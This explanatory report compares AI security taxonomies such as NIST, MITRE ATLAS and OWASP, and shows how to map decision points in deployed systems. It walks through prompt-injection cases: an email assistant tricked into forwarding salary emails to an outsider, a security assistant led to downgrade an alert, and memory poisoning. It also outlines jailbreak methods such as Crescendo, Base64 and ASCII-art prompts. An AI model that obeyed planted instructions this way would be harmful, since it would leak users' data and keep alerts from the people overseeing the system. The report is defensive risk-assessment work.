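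Each technique also has one or more platforms, such as predictive, generative or agentic AI, and a maturity label of Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Acquiring public AI artifacts (files such as models and datasets) is labeled Realized, while learning from a target's technical blogs is labeled Feasible. An assessor can learn more about likelihood from these labels than from NIST's identifiers, but can't use them as the probability that someone will attack a particular system, because they apply to a technique in general.

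MITRE has recently added a lot of material on agents, for which NIST has no separate identifiers. It created the AI version of Lateral Movement in October 2025, and notes in the definition that agents often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. MITRE (2026) reported in May that its Secure AI project had helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

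In February, MITRE (2026) also published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent already in use that can act without continuous human oversight. The team mapped the behaviour it found to ATLAS, diagrammed how the attacks unfolded and identified the techniques attackers depended on. A defence against one of these "chokepoints" may stop several attacks at once. This would be hard to see if each incident were given a separate label.

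Government agencies also refer readers to ATLAS. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends it for information on AI threats and attackers' tactics. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists both ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy as references.

Kiribuchi and colleagues found no entry in ATLAS version 4.8.0 for attribute inference, property inference, adversarial fine-tuning or prompt stealing (working out someone's prompt from the model's output). MITRE has changed ATLAS considerably since then, so this criticism is worth checking against the current release before repeating it.

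### A list of priorities

OWASP, an international organisation known for its list of the ten main security risks in web applications, also publishes a Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs). The 2025 list of the most critical vulnerabilities includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, supply-chain weaknesses, and leakage of the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

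The list is practical and short enough for a development team to go through in one meeting. Kiribuchi and colleagues praise its clarity but note that it gives limited insight into what attackers must be able to do or how their methods work. It also concentrates on language models, so a team working on a face-verification system or a conventional spam filter would need something else.

Entries on the OWASP list can overlap because some describe methods of attack and others describe results. For example, prompt injection is a method, while disclosure of sensitive information is a result that can come from prompt injection or from a developer's mistake. Anyone counting incidents by OWASP entry should therefore decide beforehand whether one event can count twice.

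### An email assistant that forwards private mail

To compare the schemes, suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read their mail, summarise it and send messages. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant to find recent emails about salaries and forward them to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the attacker's instructions and forwards the salary emails.

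The attacker has not stolen a password or broken into a server. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) compares such attacks to the "confused deputy", a long-standing problem in computer security in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority. Conventional penetration testers usually look for unauthorised access or control, so they might examine every account and machine in this example and find nothing wrong.

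The schemes classify the attack as follows.

| Scheme | Closest entry | How it records the harm |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Indirect prompt injection (.015), with compromising connected resources (.039) | Privacy compromise |
| Japan AISI, second edition | H, prompt injection, on the input surface | Leakage of reference information (confidentiality), or system compromise (mainly integrity) |
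| ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), as one step of several | Exfiltration |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2025 | Prompt injection | Disclosure of sensitive information, as a second entry |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Prompt injection | Consequences discussed under each threat |
| BSI, 2022 study | Evasion | A shift in the model's output |

Five of the six agree on the name. The exception is BSI, whose 2022 definitions make this attack "evasion" because the email is a specially crafted input that shifts the model's output. BSI reserves "privacy attack" for extracting information from the model, so that term doesn't fit, although it sounds more natural: the salary emails were in the mailbox. If two organisations pooled their incident records and one used BSI's three groups, its records would put this attack in the same category as wearing a disguise to fool a face check.

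The NCSC's 2023 guidelines have a similar difficulty. They give three examples of effects, and the closest to this case is that users can perform unauthorised actions. But the attacker isn't a user of the assistant, and the employee who uses it only asked for a summary.

The schemes disagree more about the harm. NIST treats it as a loss of privacy. Under Japan AISI's scheme, an assessor could reasonably choose either a leak of reference information or system compromise. Losing the salary emails is a leak of reference information because the assistant consults them. But the guide's tables list that impact for attackers who give input to the model directly. For attackers who plant material for the model to read, the tables list system compromise and unintended refusal instead. Japan AISI says that the tables summarise published research and do not set limits, so the safest course is to record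 both the leak and the compromise.

ATLAS differs by splitting the attack across several entries. The attacker sets up an email account (Resource Development), gets a message into the mailbox (Initial Access), injects the prompt, has the assistant gather the salary emails (Collection) and receives them (Exfiltration). Even so, Exfiltration is an imperfect fit, because MITRE's definition begins with stealing AI artifacts or information about the AI system, and the emails are neither, although the definition also mentions stealing data from a network.

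The numbers of techniques or categories that suppliers claim to cover therefore can't be compared across schemes. A supplier who claims to cover "five ATLAS techniques" may have dealt with a single attack, while one who claims to cover "one NIST category" may have dealt with many.

The schemes also treat the attacker's route differently. NIST has separate identifiers for prompt injection in general and for the indirect kind. Japan AISI puts both under H and records the difference as a capability. The route matters a great deal to this company because an attacker would need an employee's account to type into the assistant, while anyone can send an email.

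The labels would all stay the same if employees had to approve every message before the assistant sent it, although this might prevent the harm. They also don't distinguish an attack from an ordinary mistake by the assistant. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose a stricter test, which counts a failure as a penetration only if there is a feasible path for an attacker, a defined threat model, observable behaviour governed by AI, and a violation of something the system is supposed to achieve. If the assistant forwarded the salary emails because it misread an employee's request, there would be a failure but no attack.

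### Choosing a scheme

An organisation's legal jurisdiction may decide which scheme it uses. If a regulator, customer or contract specifies a document, the organisation should use that document's terms even if another scheme fits the system better. Otherwise, UK organisations have good reason to start with the NCSC's principles, and German ones with BSI's guides, because the people who review their work are likely to know them. A supplier that sells in several countries may prefer ISO/IEC 27090, but using it would not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act, because only a harmonised standard can do that.

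The choice of scheme also depends on the type of system. BSI's three groups may be enough for a first look at an image classifier. For a chatbot, the OWASP list is a quick place to start, but the team will need a more detailed scheme to describe what an attacker must be able to do. ATLAS is better suited to agents and to any system where an attacker would have to get through a network first. An organisation that trains a model with partners should look at the annex on federated learning in ISO/IEC 27090.

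Japan AISI's guide is the best candidate for use in writing test cases. *「AIシステムに対する既知の攻撃と影響」に関する更新*, the notice that announced the second edition, recommends using the guide's links between attacks and impacts to draft risk and attack scenarios for red teams. In the email example, a tester could take prompt injection as the method, a planted message as the capability and a leak of reference information as the result to look for. The tester would still have to decide how many attempts to make and what counts as success.

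ATLAS is usually the better choice for reporting incidents. Many security teams already know ATT&CK, and they can use a sequence of techniques to see where they might have stopped the intruder. If a report lists only "prompt injection", they can't tell whether the attacker first had to steal an account.

Organisations can record more than one label, and Kiribuchi and colleagues provide tables that match Japan AISI's types to NIST's identifiers and to ATLAS. Converting from NIST to AISI is easier than the reverse. NIST's .015 maps directly to type H, but type H corresponds to six NIST identifiers, and type D (data poisoning) corresponds to five. A company that stored only the AISI letter would have to return to the facts of the case to identify the NIST entry.

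Some of the matches are also debatable. The tables pair attribute inference with reconstruction (.032), although NIST describes them as different attacks. They show no NIST equivalent for code injection, even though NIST mentions malicious code under .051. They also predate Japan AISI's second edition, so they have no row for knowledge poisoning. An incident record should therefore include a few plain sentences on what the attacker did, what access they had and what resulted, so that someone can reclassify the incident when the schemes change.

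## Checking whether a taxonomy covers more than one decision boundary

In the invented spam filter example, a sender succeeds by getting a message across one decision boundary. Many deployed systems are more complicated. For example, a message may have to get past two filters and a suspicious employee, and a sender who fails can try again later. If a taxonomy covers only attacks on a single boundary, an assessor who relies on it could miss much of what determines whether an attack does harm.

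Allahbakhsh and colleagues similarly criticise research on adversarial machine learning as "often model-centric or pipeline-centric". Taxonomies take most of their categories from that research, so they may cover only single decision boundaries. To assess this, it helps to check whether a taxonomy has a place for each of the following four items.

- Several models: attacks that have to get past more than one model.
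- Repetition and sequence: attackers who try many times, or whose attack takes several steps.
- Rules and people: the fixed rules and human reviewers that stand between a model's output and its effects.
- Purpose: harm judged by what the system is for, and not by whether one output was wrong.

An assessor using the NIST taxonomy picks an identifier and fills in the five dimensions, so anything that fits neither is likely to be missing from the record, even if the taxonomy's text mentions it.

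### What "only a decision boundary" means

Vassilev and colleagues write that most predictive models "learn only a decision boundary", which describes what a model learns in training. A discriminative model, such as logistic regression, learns where to separate the classes without learning what a typical member of each class looks like. Another kind of model, used as a spam filter, might learn how many links junk mail and ordinary mail each tend to contain, and classify messages from that. The word "only" contrasts these two ways of modelling data and does not refer to the number of models in a system.

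Even one model can have many decision boundaries. An object detector classifies the contents of many boxes in a picture, at different scales, and Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker who wants to hide an object has to cause misclassification in several of those boxes. Other models, such as a regression model that outputs a price, have no decision boundary, and the taxonomy includes poisoning attacks on linear regression. It also includes membership inference, which doesn't change the model's predictions.

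The claim is false if applied to the whole taxonomy. It is more plausible for evasion, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as creating samples whose classification the attacker can change. That description involves one input, one model and one changed label.

### Attacks that have to get past several models

In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues discuss several models together under the heading of transferability. An attacker trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of it to make adversarial examples, and then submits them to the target model. According to several studies they cite, this works partly because different models learn intersecting decision boundaries. Other researchers found small "universal" changes that cause errors on most images and carry over from one network design to another.

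However, a transfer attack has to defeat only one model that belongs to someone else, since the substitute is the attacker's own tool. The research still matters to a system with two checks because a single edit may get past both models if they have learned similar boundaries. The second check then adds less protection than its owner expects.

The commercial phishing detector mentioned earlier is a better example of several models in one system. It is an ensemble whose models analyse different aspects of a page's image. But an ensemble that combines its models' scores may still have only one decision boundary.

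Suppose the owner of the spam filter adds a second filter with this rule:

score = words + 6 × links − 20

If the owner averages the two scores, the result is 2 × words + 5 × links − 22.5. This is another straight line, so the sender still has one boundary to cross. If a message has to pass each filter separately, the sender has two boundaries to cross. A message with 8 suspicious words and 1 link scores 3 on the original filter and −6 on the new one. Its average of −1.5 gets it through the ensemble, but the original filter would stop it if the two worked separately. An assessor who wrote "evasion, .022" for both arrangements would not distinguish between them.

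Vassilev and colleagues describe generative AI systems in which separate models check the user's input or the main model's output for harmful content. They warn that attackers can target these checkers too, and that a checker's failures may be correlated with those of the model it monitors. They also cite an attack designed for a system of multiple models. The taxonomy's text therefore covers more than one decision boundary, but its index has no entry or dimension for the number of models an attack has to defeat.

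### Repeated attempts and attacks in several steps

Black-box evasion relies on repeated queries. In the Boundary Attack, the attacker sees only the label the model returns for each query, and searches for an adversarial example by moving at random along the decision boundary. Later methods need fewer queries. Vassilev and colleagues treat the number of queries mainly as something attackers want to reduce, and all the queries go to one model.

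Their generative chapter has more on sequences. In the Crescendo attack, someone starts with apparently harmless prompts and adapts later ones to the chatbot's replies until it gives a forbidden answer. The attack's developers first did this manually, then used a second language model to write the prompts. In a multi-stage injection, a planted instruction sends the model to another page, which contains more instructions. A malicious email can also spread like a computer worm by telling an assistant to send similar emails to all the user's contacts.

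Some attacks on predictive models also have several steps. Backdoor poisoning, for example, requires access both during training and after deployment. Model extraction is often only preparation for another attack, because an attacker who has worked out a model's weights can then use white-box methods against it.

The taxonomy does better on this test than on the previous one. An assessor can list two stages or two capabilities for one attack, and query access at least shows that the attacker can keep trying. But the assessor can't record the order of the steps or the number of attempts. A long Crescendo conversation and a single blunt request both have the identifier .018, although a company could detect the first halfway through and has only one chance to stop the second. Vassilev and colleagues caution that tests may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can do.

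### Rules and people around the model

According to a note at the front of the NIST taxonomy, "system" may refer to the wider organisation or society in which people design, develop and deploy the technology. The text also uses "AI system", "AI technology" and "AI application" interchangeably. One assessor could therefore count the employees who review a model's output as part of the system, while another counted only the software, and both could claim to be following NIST.

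Analysts checked the phishing detector's uncertain cases, so the attackers faced a second obstacle. Vassilev and colleagues report how the attackers altered their pages but not how many of the altered pages fooled an analyst, and an assessor would need that figure to judge the harm.

Rules appear mostly as mitigations, such as keyword filters, limits on the number of queries, identity checks on users, bans for suspicious behaviour, and narrow interfaces between a model and untrustworthy data. This list is useful for designing defences, but the taxonomy has no category for an attack that got past an identity check or persuaded a reviewer. The closest category is the attacker's knowledge, since a white-box attacker knows what defences are in place, but it doesn't cover whether the attacker deceived a reviewer.

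Allahbakhsh and colleagues give an example where this omission would matter. A company's security team uses an AI assistant to summarise alerts and recommend how serious each one is. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident and doesn't pass it to a human analyst. NIST's identifier for indirect prompt injection (.015) describes the method correctly but leaves out the most important fact, that the person who could have stopped the attack never saw the alert.

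The NIST taxonomy fails this test as a way of classifying attacks, although its advice on defence covers some of the same ground.

### Harm judged by the system's purpose

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) raised the question of purpose when commenting on the taxonomy's first draft, NIST's *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019). SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269* gives an example of one model used in two places. The model counts people in a video frame and can save a small picture each time it counts someone.

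At a secure door, the model backs up a badge reader and a PIN pad. The policy allows people in only if they have used both, and saving the pictures helps with audits. In a chain of pharmacies, the same model counts queuing customers so that managers can plan staffing. The policy there protects customers' identities, so picture saving must stay off.

Suppose that the model tends to miss people in winter hats. At the door this is a security weakness, because an intruder in a hat could follow an employee inside. At the pharmacy it makes the count less accurate, and managers may find it harder to compare shops in warm and cold regions, but nobody has violated the security policy. SEI argues that this is true even if somebody designs a hat to fool the model. Turning on the pictures, by contrast, does no harm at the door but violates the pharmacy's policy, even if the model's count is correct.

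Under the NIST taxonomy, using the specially designed hat would count as evasion in both places. Breaking into the pharmacy's software to turn on the pictures would probably fall outside the taxonomy, because that attack would not exploit anything the model had learned.

Judging harm by purpose is harder than this example suggests, because people define purpose differently. SEI uses the security policy, which for the pharmacy does not mention accuracy. Allahbakhsh and colleagues use the operational objective, meaning an outcome or constraint the system is expected to preserve. The pharmacy installed the model to plan its staffing. If that counts as an operational objective, a prankster who hands out the special hats and leaves the shop short of staff has violated it, but has not violated the security policy. An assessor should settle which definition applies before testing starts, or the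 result will depend on who reads it.

The NIST taxonomy comes closest to passing this check. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as forcing a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce predictions that suit the attacker. The first half refers to purpose and would let an assessor ignore a wrong output that doesn't affect those objectives. But the second half concerns predictions, and the entry for evasion (.022) requires only a changed classification. An assessor in a hurry can therefore choose .022 without considering purpose, although a careful one can record it under the attacker's goal.

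### What a boundary can mean for a generative model

The term "decision boundary" fits generative models less well. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability at each step. It has no built-in classes for "answer" and "refuse", but people can sort its replies into these classes and then talk loosely about a boundary between prompts that get an answer and prompts that get a refusal.

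This comparison is useful up to a point. Some attackers search for extra text that makes the model start its reply with "Sure", much as DeepFool searches for a change that flips a label. Other attacks use prompts that the model can interpret but that its safety training did not cover, such as a request in an uncommon language or in Base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters. One can picture these prompts as lying where training never set the boundary.

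It can be hard to tell which side of the boundary a prompt is on, because many systems choose tokens partly at random and can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Somebody has to decide how to classify a prompt that is refused 97 times out of 100. Replies can also fall between a refusal and an answer. A model may begin with "Sure" and then write something useless, or refuse and then give half the answer.

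Another problem is that there is no agreed way to measure how far a prompt is from the boundary, as there was for the spam filter's message, which was 4 units away. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. A chatbot that blocks the ordinary word may respond to the drawing with harmful information. They put the difference in meaning between the two prompts at "precisely zero", but the difference in characters is large.

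Many prompt injections do not involve refusal. When the email assistant in the previous section forwarded the salary emails, it was doing something its owner allowed. The fault was that it followed the wrong person's instructions.

A chatbot may include a separate classifier that labels text as harmful or harmless, and that classifier has an ordinary decision boundary. Test reports are clearer if they use "decision boundary" only for such classifiers and state how often the chatbot itself did what the attacker wanted.

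### The same tests on ATLAS and ISO/IEC 27090

ATLAS clearly passes the test for multi-step attacks, because MITRE built it around the sequence of an intrusion. An assessor can also enter two evaded models as separate steps, which the NIST index does not provide for. ATLAS is weaker on rules and people, since its entries for the email example do not cover an approval step. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say that it deliberately catalogues techniques without defining what counts as a successful attack "at mission level".

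ISO/IEC 27090 seems to cover attacks one at a time. Its annex on federated learning involves many computers, but they train one shared model, so the annex doesn't help with attacks that have to defeat several models. The standard describes the consequences of each threat, which is a start on judging harm by purpose, but a limited one because it focuses on threats to the owner. A pharmacy using the standard might consider its own losses carefully and give less thought to the customers in the pictures.

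### The critics and the reply

Under the heading "Over-Emphasis on Misclassification", SEI also pointed out that the 2019 draft defined several terms as if every model were a classifier. For example, the draft defined an ensemble as a classification method that uses multiple classifiers, although people also use ensembles to predict numbers.

SEI also argued that a deployed system has more targets for attackers than a model in a laboratory. It listed six sets of data in a working system, including benchmark data, which the owner uses to check that the model still performs well. An attacker who tampered with the benchmark data could make a good model look bad, so that the owner wasted money retraining it, or make a failing model look good. The draft had a label only for the first of these attacks.

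NIST has since dealt with part of this criticism. Vassilev and colleagues now define ensemble learning as combining the predictions of multiple models, without mentioning classification, and include attacks on clustering and regression. But the 2025 index still has no entry for tampering with benchmark data. Anyone who quotes SEI's comments against the current edition should check each point separately.

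*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) criticises the newer NIST guidelines for leaving decisions to system owners "without addressing deployment-specific goals or sensitive areas". Shapira and colleagues had a reason to look for gaps because they were introducing their own risk assessment framework, but NIST agrees that it leaves these decisions to others. FRAME deliberately goes further than NIST by asking the owner how severe different kinds of failure would be. It scores each type of attack separately, so an assessor would apparently still have to work out what happens when an attacker combines two.

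The main reply to these critics is that a taxonomy is a vocabulary. On this view, wider attacks belong to other frameworks, such as penetration testing for the whole system and risk management for the organisation. Vassilev and colleagues offer their taxonomy as a starting point that does not cover everything. A shared vocabulary is needed. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) found no clear line of communication between the researchers who study flaws in learning algorithms and the people who run systems that use them. April Galyardt and Nathan VanHoudnos, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on SEI's comments. Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept much of this reply and describe the existing frameworks as complementary to their own proposal.

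The reply is convincing about purpose, because an assessor could not learn from any general document that a pharmacy cares more about its customers' pictures than about its count. It also works fairly well for rules and people, since who approves which message differs from company to company, although a taxonomy could at least include a category for "human review".

The argument is less convincing for attacks that involve several models or a sequence of steps. These are features of the attack and recur in many systems, so a vocabulary of attacks ought to have words for them. ATLAS shows that this is possible for steps. NIST could do something similar by adding a dimension for what the attack has to get past, with values such as "one model", "several models in turn" and "a model and a human reviewer".

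SEI warned that people may underestimate their risk if a taxonomy's definitions don't prompt them to consider a case and the text doesn't mention the omission. Until NIST adds such a dimension, an assessor can write the missing facts next to the identifier: which models, rules and people the attack had to get past, in what order, after how many attempts, and which of the system's purposes it defeated.

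## Mapping the decision points of a deployed system

To record what an attack got past, an assessor needs a map of the system's decision points, the places where a model, a rule or a person determines what happens next. An attack path is the sequence of decision points an attacker must get past to cause a given harm.

A spam detector can have several decision points. Facebook's has four layers, all of which mix machine learning with other techniques. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) explain that the top layers block attacks at scale, so few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. A spammer has to get past all four layers, so testing only the bottom one would reveal little about how much spam reaches users.

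### Four steps and an example

A hypothetical bank lets customers open accounts online. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. A document-forgery model checks whether the document is genuine, and a face-match model compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. A fraudster must pass both checks to open an account. The assessor can map this system in four steps.

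1. Name the harm and who suffers it. Here, a fraudster opens an account in the name of somebody who never applied for one. A wrong answer from the face-match model is not yet a harm, because the forgery model may still stop the application.
2. List every model, rule and person that could stop the harm. This bank has only the two models. A real bank would probably also have a rule against using the same document twice, and staff who look at doubtful applications.
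3. Draw the attack paths, working backwards from the harm. The assessor finds everything that can create an account and then what has to happen before each of them does so. Starting from the app's welcome screen tends to turn up only the route its designers intended.
4. At each decision point, mark what the attacker controls and what they can see.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues begin their testing workflow in much the same way, by identifying what the system is supposed to achieve before they look for places where an attacker could influence it.

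What the fraudster controls depends largely on how the app gets its pictures. If it accepts image files, they can edit every pixel of the document and the selfie. If it accepts only pictures it takes itself, and they can't bypass that restriction, they need to show the camera a convincing card and face. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) report in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that physical attacks of this kind take far more effort than replacing an image. They also found that objects designed to fool a model often worked in some frames of a video and failed in others, so they suggest treating inconsistent results as a possible sign of an attack.

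The feedback a fraudster gets affects how quickly they can improve. A fraudster who reads "document not accepted" learns which half of the application to work on, while one who gets a plain refusal the next day learns much less. Apruzzese and colleagues describe some systems as invisible to attackers, who get no usable feedback and may not know that a model has examined what they did.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best candidate. Even this attacker needs a way to tell which candidate is best, such as a score from the detector or from a copy of it.

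### Decision points in series

Suppose the bank's testers submit 1,000 fraudulent applications and report a separate total for each model. The forgery model passes 200 and the face-match model passes 100. The bank cannot tell from these totals how many applications pass both models.

If the failures are independent, the face-match model passes 10% of the 200 applications that got past the forgery model, which makes 20 successful frauds, or 2% of all attempts. If half of the 200 also pass the face match, there are 100 successful frauds, or 10% of all attempts. Each model's individual test results are the same in both cases, but fraudsters succeed five times as often in the second.

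For any number of decision points in series, the general formula is:

P(pass all) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

A₁ means the attack passes the first point, A₂ means it passes the second, and so on. The vertical bar means "given that". For the bank, the formula gives 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 if the failures are independent and 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 if they are not.

Without the conditional figure, an assessor can still bound the share of attacks that pass both models. It can't exceed 10%, the pass rate of the stricter model, and it could be zero if the 100 applications that pass the face match are all among the 800 that the forgery model stops. If a report gives only the 20% and 10% pass rates, 2% is a guess unless somebody has checked that the failures are independent.

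If the testers ran the face match only on applications that had already passed the forgery model, the 10% is a conditional rate, and 2% is correct without assuming independence. Testers can avoid confusion most simply by sending the same applications through both models and counting those that pass both.

At the upper limit, every application that passes the face match also passes the forgery model. If the bank switched off the forgery model, no more of these 1,000 applications would succeed, although real fraudsters would probably notice and change their methods. Improving the forgery model might not help much either. Suppose a new version passes only 100 of the applications instead of 200. If the face match was already stopping the other 100, the fraudsters' success rate is still 10%.

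Real systems also put models in series. Miao et al. (2023) tested Google's phishing-page detector, in which a page has to get past two classifiers. They cite more than 3.5 million browser warnings a week in July 2022.

### Alternative paths

Now suppose the bank adds a fallback for applicants whose cameras don't work. They can video-call an employee, and 4% of fraudsters get past the employee. A fraudster who knows the odds and can try only one route will choose the easier one. If the models' failures are independent, the video call is easier, and improving either model can't bring the fraudster's chance of success below 4%.

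A fraudster who tries both routes succeeds if either works:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term avoids counting the same fraudster twice. When the routes are independent, it is easier to multiply the chances of failure and subtract the result from 1. With 2% for the app and 4% for the call, that gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.96, or about 5.9%. This figure assumes one attempt on each route, and further attempts would raise it.

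Correlation helps the attacker when decision points are in series, because the same attacks pass every point, but it reduces the total when they are alternative routes, because some of the fraudsters who succeed on the call would have succeeded in the app anyway. The total for the two routes must be between 4%, if everyone who could beat the app could also beat the employee, and 6%, if nobody could beat both. Assuming independence is therefore a much smaller mistake for these routes than for the two models in series, where the range was 0% to 10%.

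For a larger map, the assessor works out each series and each set of alternatives separately, then combines the results, and can use software if the map is complicated. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) presents an algorithm that calculates the attacker's prospects this way, then runs the calculation backwards to find how much they depend on each control. For the bank, the assessor could measure that dependence by hand, changing one figure at a time.

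### Why failures go together

Models may share gaps in their training data. For example, if the bank's suppliers both trained their models on old collections of documents, a country's new identity card may be missing from both collections. The forgery model then has no basis for recognising the genuine card, and the face-match model may perform badly because of the way the card's portrait is printed.

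Shared inputs are another cause. Both of the bank's models depend on the app to supply real pictures. A fraudster who can replace the camera feed with their own files can send a clean digital forgery to one model and a deepfake to the other. One weakness in the app then defeats both models, even if their designs have nothing in common.

Attacks may also transfer from one model to another. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the target model is and on the complexity of the substitute model used to develop the attack. If the bank buys a second forgery model to back up the first, transfer between those two is a greater concern than transfer between forgery detection and face matching, because both forgery models would do the same job.

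Both models can fail on the same applications even if the models have nothing in common, because some attackers are more skilled than others. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applications come from skilled fraudsters. Of these, 120 pass the forgery model and 80 pass the face match. Of the other 800, 80 pass the forgery model and 20 pass the face match. The overall pass rates are still 20% and 10%. If the failures are independent within each group, 48 skilled fraudsters and 2 unskilled ones pass both models. That makes 50 frauds, or 5%, which is two and a half times the 2% expected if failures were independent across all applications.

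Correlation can also work against the attacker. A fraudster who blurs the document to hide signs of forgery may make the portrait too unclear to match. The assessor has to measure whether correlation helps or hinders the attacker.

Evtimov and colleagues recommend using several models that check each other. But they leave open whether one input can fool both a model and the filter meant to protect it, and whether using more models makes attacks harder. A second model may well be worth having, but the assessor shouldn't multiply the two models' pass rates and report the result as the level of protection.

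### Program logic between the models

Evtimov and colleagues had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and tried to attack them. They found that vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate did not fix these vulnerabilities.

The bank could easily make such an error. Suppose it scored each model's result out of 100 and opened an account if the two scores added up to at least 120. A fraudster pastes their own portrait onto a stolen document. The forgery model gives the document only 30, but the face match gives 95 because the selfie and the portrait show the same person. The total is 125, so the bank opens the account. A more accurate face-match model would give this fraudster an even higher score. The bank needs a separate minimum score for the document.

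Evtimov and colleagues also describe models that act on the output of other models. If an early model fails to stop an invalid input, the later ones process data they were never meant to handle. An input designed by an attacker can then compromise the system completely. Even a merely unusual input can make the later models and code behave unpredictably, which may reveal something useful to an attacker. In the systems they studied, the methods for blocking invalid inputs were less robust than the later models.

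These findings date from 2020, before companies began to deploy agents widely, and the researchers don't name the systems or say how many vulnerabilities they found. The findings are good evidence that an assessor should look at the logic between models, but they don't show how often that logic fails.

### The phishing detector

The figures for the commercial phishing detector described earlier are easy to misread without a map of its decision points. The count of 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain samples comes from Vassilev and colleagues, who cite the study by Apruzzese and colleagues. The conference slides by Apruzzese and colleagues instead give about 9,000 uncertain samples for July 2022 alone. The two totals may count different things, so anyone who quotes one should give its source.

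The 2% obtained by dividing 100 by 4,600 is not the attackers' success rate, because the total leaves out every page that the detector confidently blocked or let through. According to the slides, the vast majority of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training set, and the researchers then looked at a small subset of the rest. They found no evidence that attackers had used gradients, the calculations behind most published attacks, although they say they can't prove that none did.

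It is unclear where on the map these pages belong. The slides describe them as close to the decision boundary and needing manual review by experts. But *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 9,000 false negatives in one month, which would mean phishing pages that the detector missed. The difference matters because an analyst may stop an uncertain page, whereas a missed page goes straight to a potential victim.

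That person is a decision point too, because a phishing page does no harm until somebody believes it. Yuan and colleagues asked 470 people to judge screenshots of websites. Half saw genuine pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw genuine pages and adversarial ones, some made by the researchers and some taken from the 100 in the earlier study. Three of the researchers' four kinds of alteration deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing did, while the fourth, added typing errors, was easier to notice.

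People also spotted the real attackers' pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The changes that got these pages past the detector may therefore have made them less convincing to people, which would help the defender. The evidence is limited because the ordinary pages came from a different collection and were judged by different people. The participants also knew they were looking for phishing, so people at home would probably miss more of both kinds.

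### Mapping an agent

An agent chooses many of its own steps, so nobody can list in advance every sequence it might follow. But its tools and permissions are limited, and an assessor can work backwards from these. For the email assistant that forwarded salary emails to an outsider, the assessor would ask which of its tools can send information out of the company.

The table maps the attacker's path. It also shows where a rule on outside addresses and an approval step would go, although the company had neither safeguard.

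| Decision point | What determines the outcome | What the attacker controls | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Mail filter | The message | Perhaps a rejection notice |
| Retrieval | The employee's request and the search software | The message's wording and timing | Nothing |
| Following the instruction | The language model | The planted text | Nothing |
| Calling the search and send tools | The same language model | The search terms and address, through the planted text | Nothing |
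| Permission to send outside | A fixed rule | The choice of address | The salary emails, if they arrive |
| Approval | The employee | Part of what the employee reads | The salary emails, if they arrive |

The language model appears in two rows, but the assessor should not treat them as independent barriers, because a model that has accepted the planted text as an instruction is likely to make the tool calls as well. Suppose it accepts the text in 30% of tests and then makes the calls the attacker wants in 90% of those. The attack gets past both points in 27% of tests, only slightly less often than it gets past the first. For the same reason, asking the model to check its own plan may add little protection.

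A fixed rule is different because no wording in the email can override it. A rule that blocks all mail to outside addresses closes this path. But the assistant may also be able to invite outsiders to meetings or share files by link, and either could lead to the same harm. The assessor has to check every permission that could move the salary data, including those unrelated to email.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues also include an agent's memory and its tools' outputs among the places where an attacker can influence it. If the assistant keeps notes from day to day, a planted email might add an instruction to the notes on Monday that takes effect on Friday, after someone has deleted the email. The path on the map would then run through the memory, and a filter that checks only Friday's messages would miss the instruction.

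### Finding what the map leaves out

People left off the map are often the easiest omission to spot, because every result that a decision point can produce has to lead somewhere, including "uncertain", "error" and "no answer". If the bank's forgery model can return "uncertain" and the map has no arrow for that result, the map is probably missing an employee, or a rule that applies when no employee is available. Leaving people out can make the assessed risk too high or too low. A reviewer may stop most doubtful applications, which makes the system safer than it looks on the map, but a manager who can approve rejected applications gives fraudsters another route.

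Fallback routes are harder to find in design documents, because teams often add them later to help customers who get stuck. The bank can look for them by comparing the number of accounts it opened with the number its models approved. If it opened 1,000 accounts last month and the models approved only 940, the other 60 came through a route that avoids the models, perhaps the video call, a branch or a tool that support staff use to fix failed applications.

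Old versions of a model can create a similar gap. Evtimov and colleagues found systems that had to keep old models running alongside new ones until the new ones had processed enough data. If the bank tests only its latest forgery model while some applications still go to the previous one, its results do not cover the path a fraudster would prefer.

A supplier's model may appear on the map as a single box, although it contains several decision points. The bank should find out who sets the threshold for a match, whether the supplier's staff review any cases, and what the service returns when it fails. If the app treats a failed request as a pass, a fraudster can get through by making the request fail.

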